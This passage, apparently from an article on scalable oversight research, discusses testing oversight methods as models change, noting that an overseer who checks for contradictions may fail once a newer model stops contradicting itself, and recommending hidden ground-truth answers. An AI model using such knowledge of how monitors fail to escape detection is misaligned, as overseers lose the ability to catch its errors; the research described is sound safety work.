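Finally, researchers would have to repeat the test when the model changes. An overseer who catches errors by looking for contradictions in a model's answers may do well until a newer model stops contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether a method still works as both the models and the problems get harder. For problems that no expert can solve, researchers could use questions whose answers will become known later, or tasks whose results a computer can check. They would need to hide those answers and the results of those checks from the overseer until the trial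 is over.
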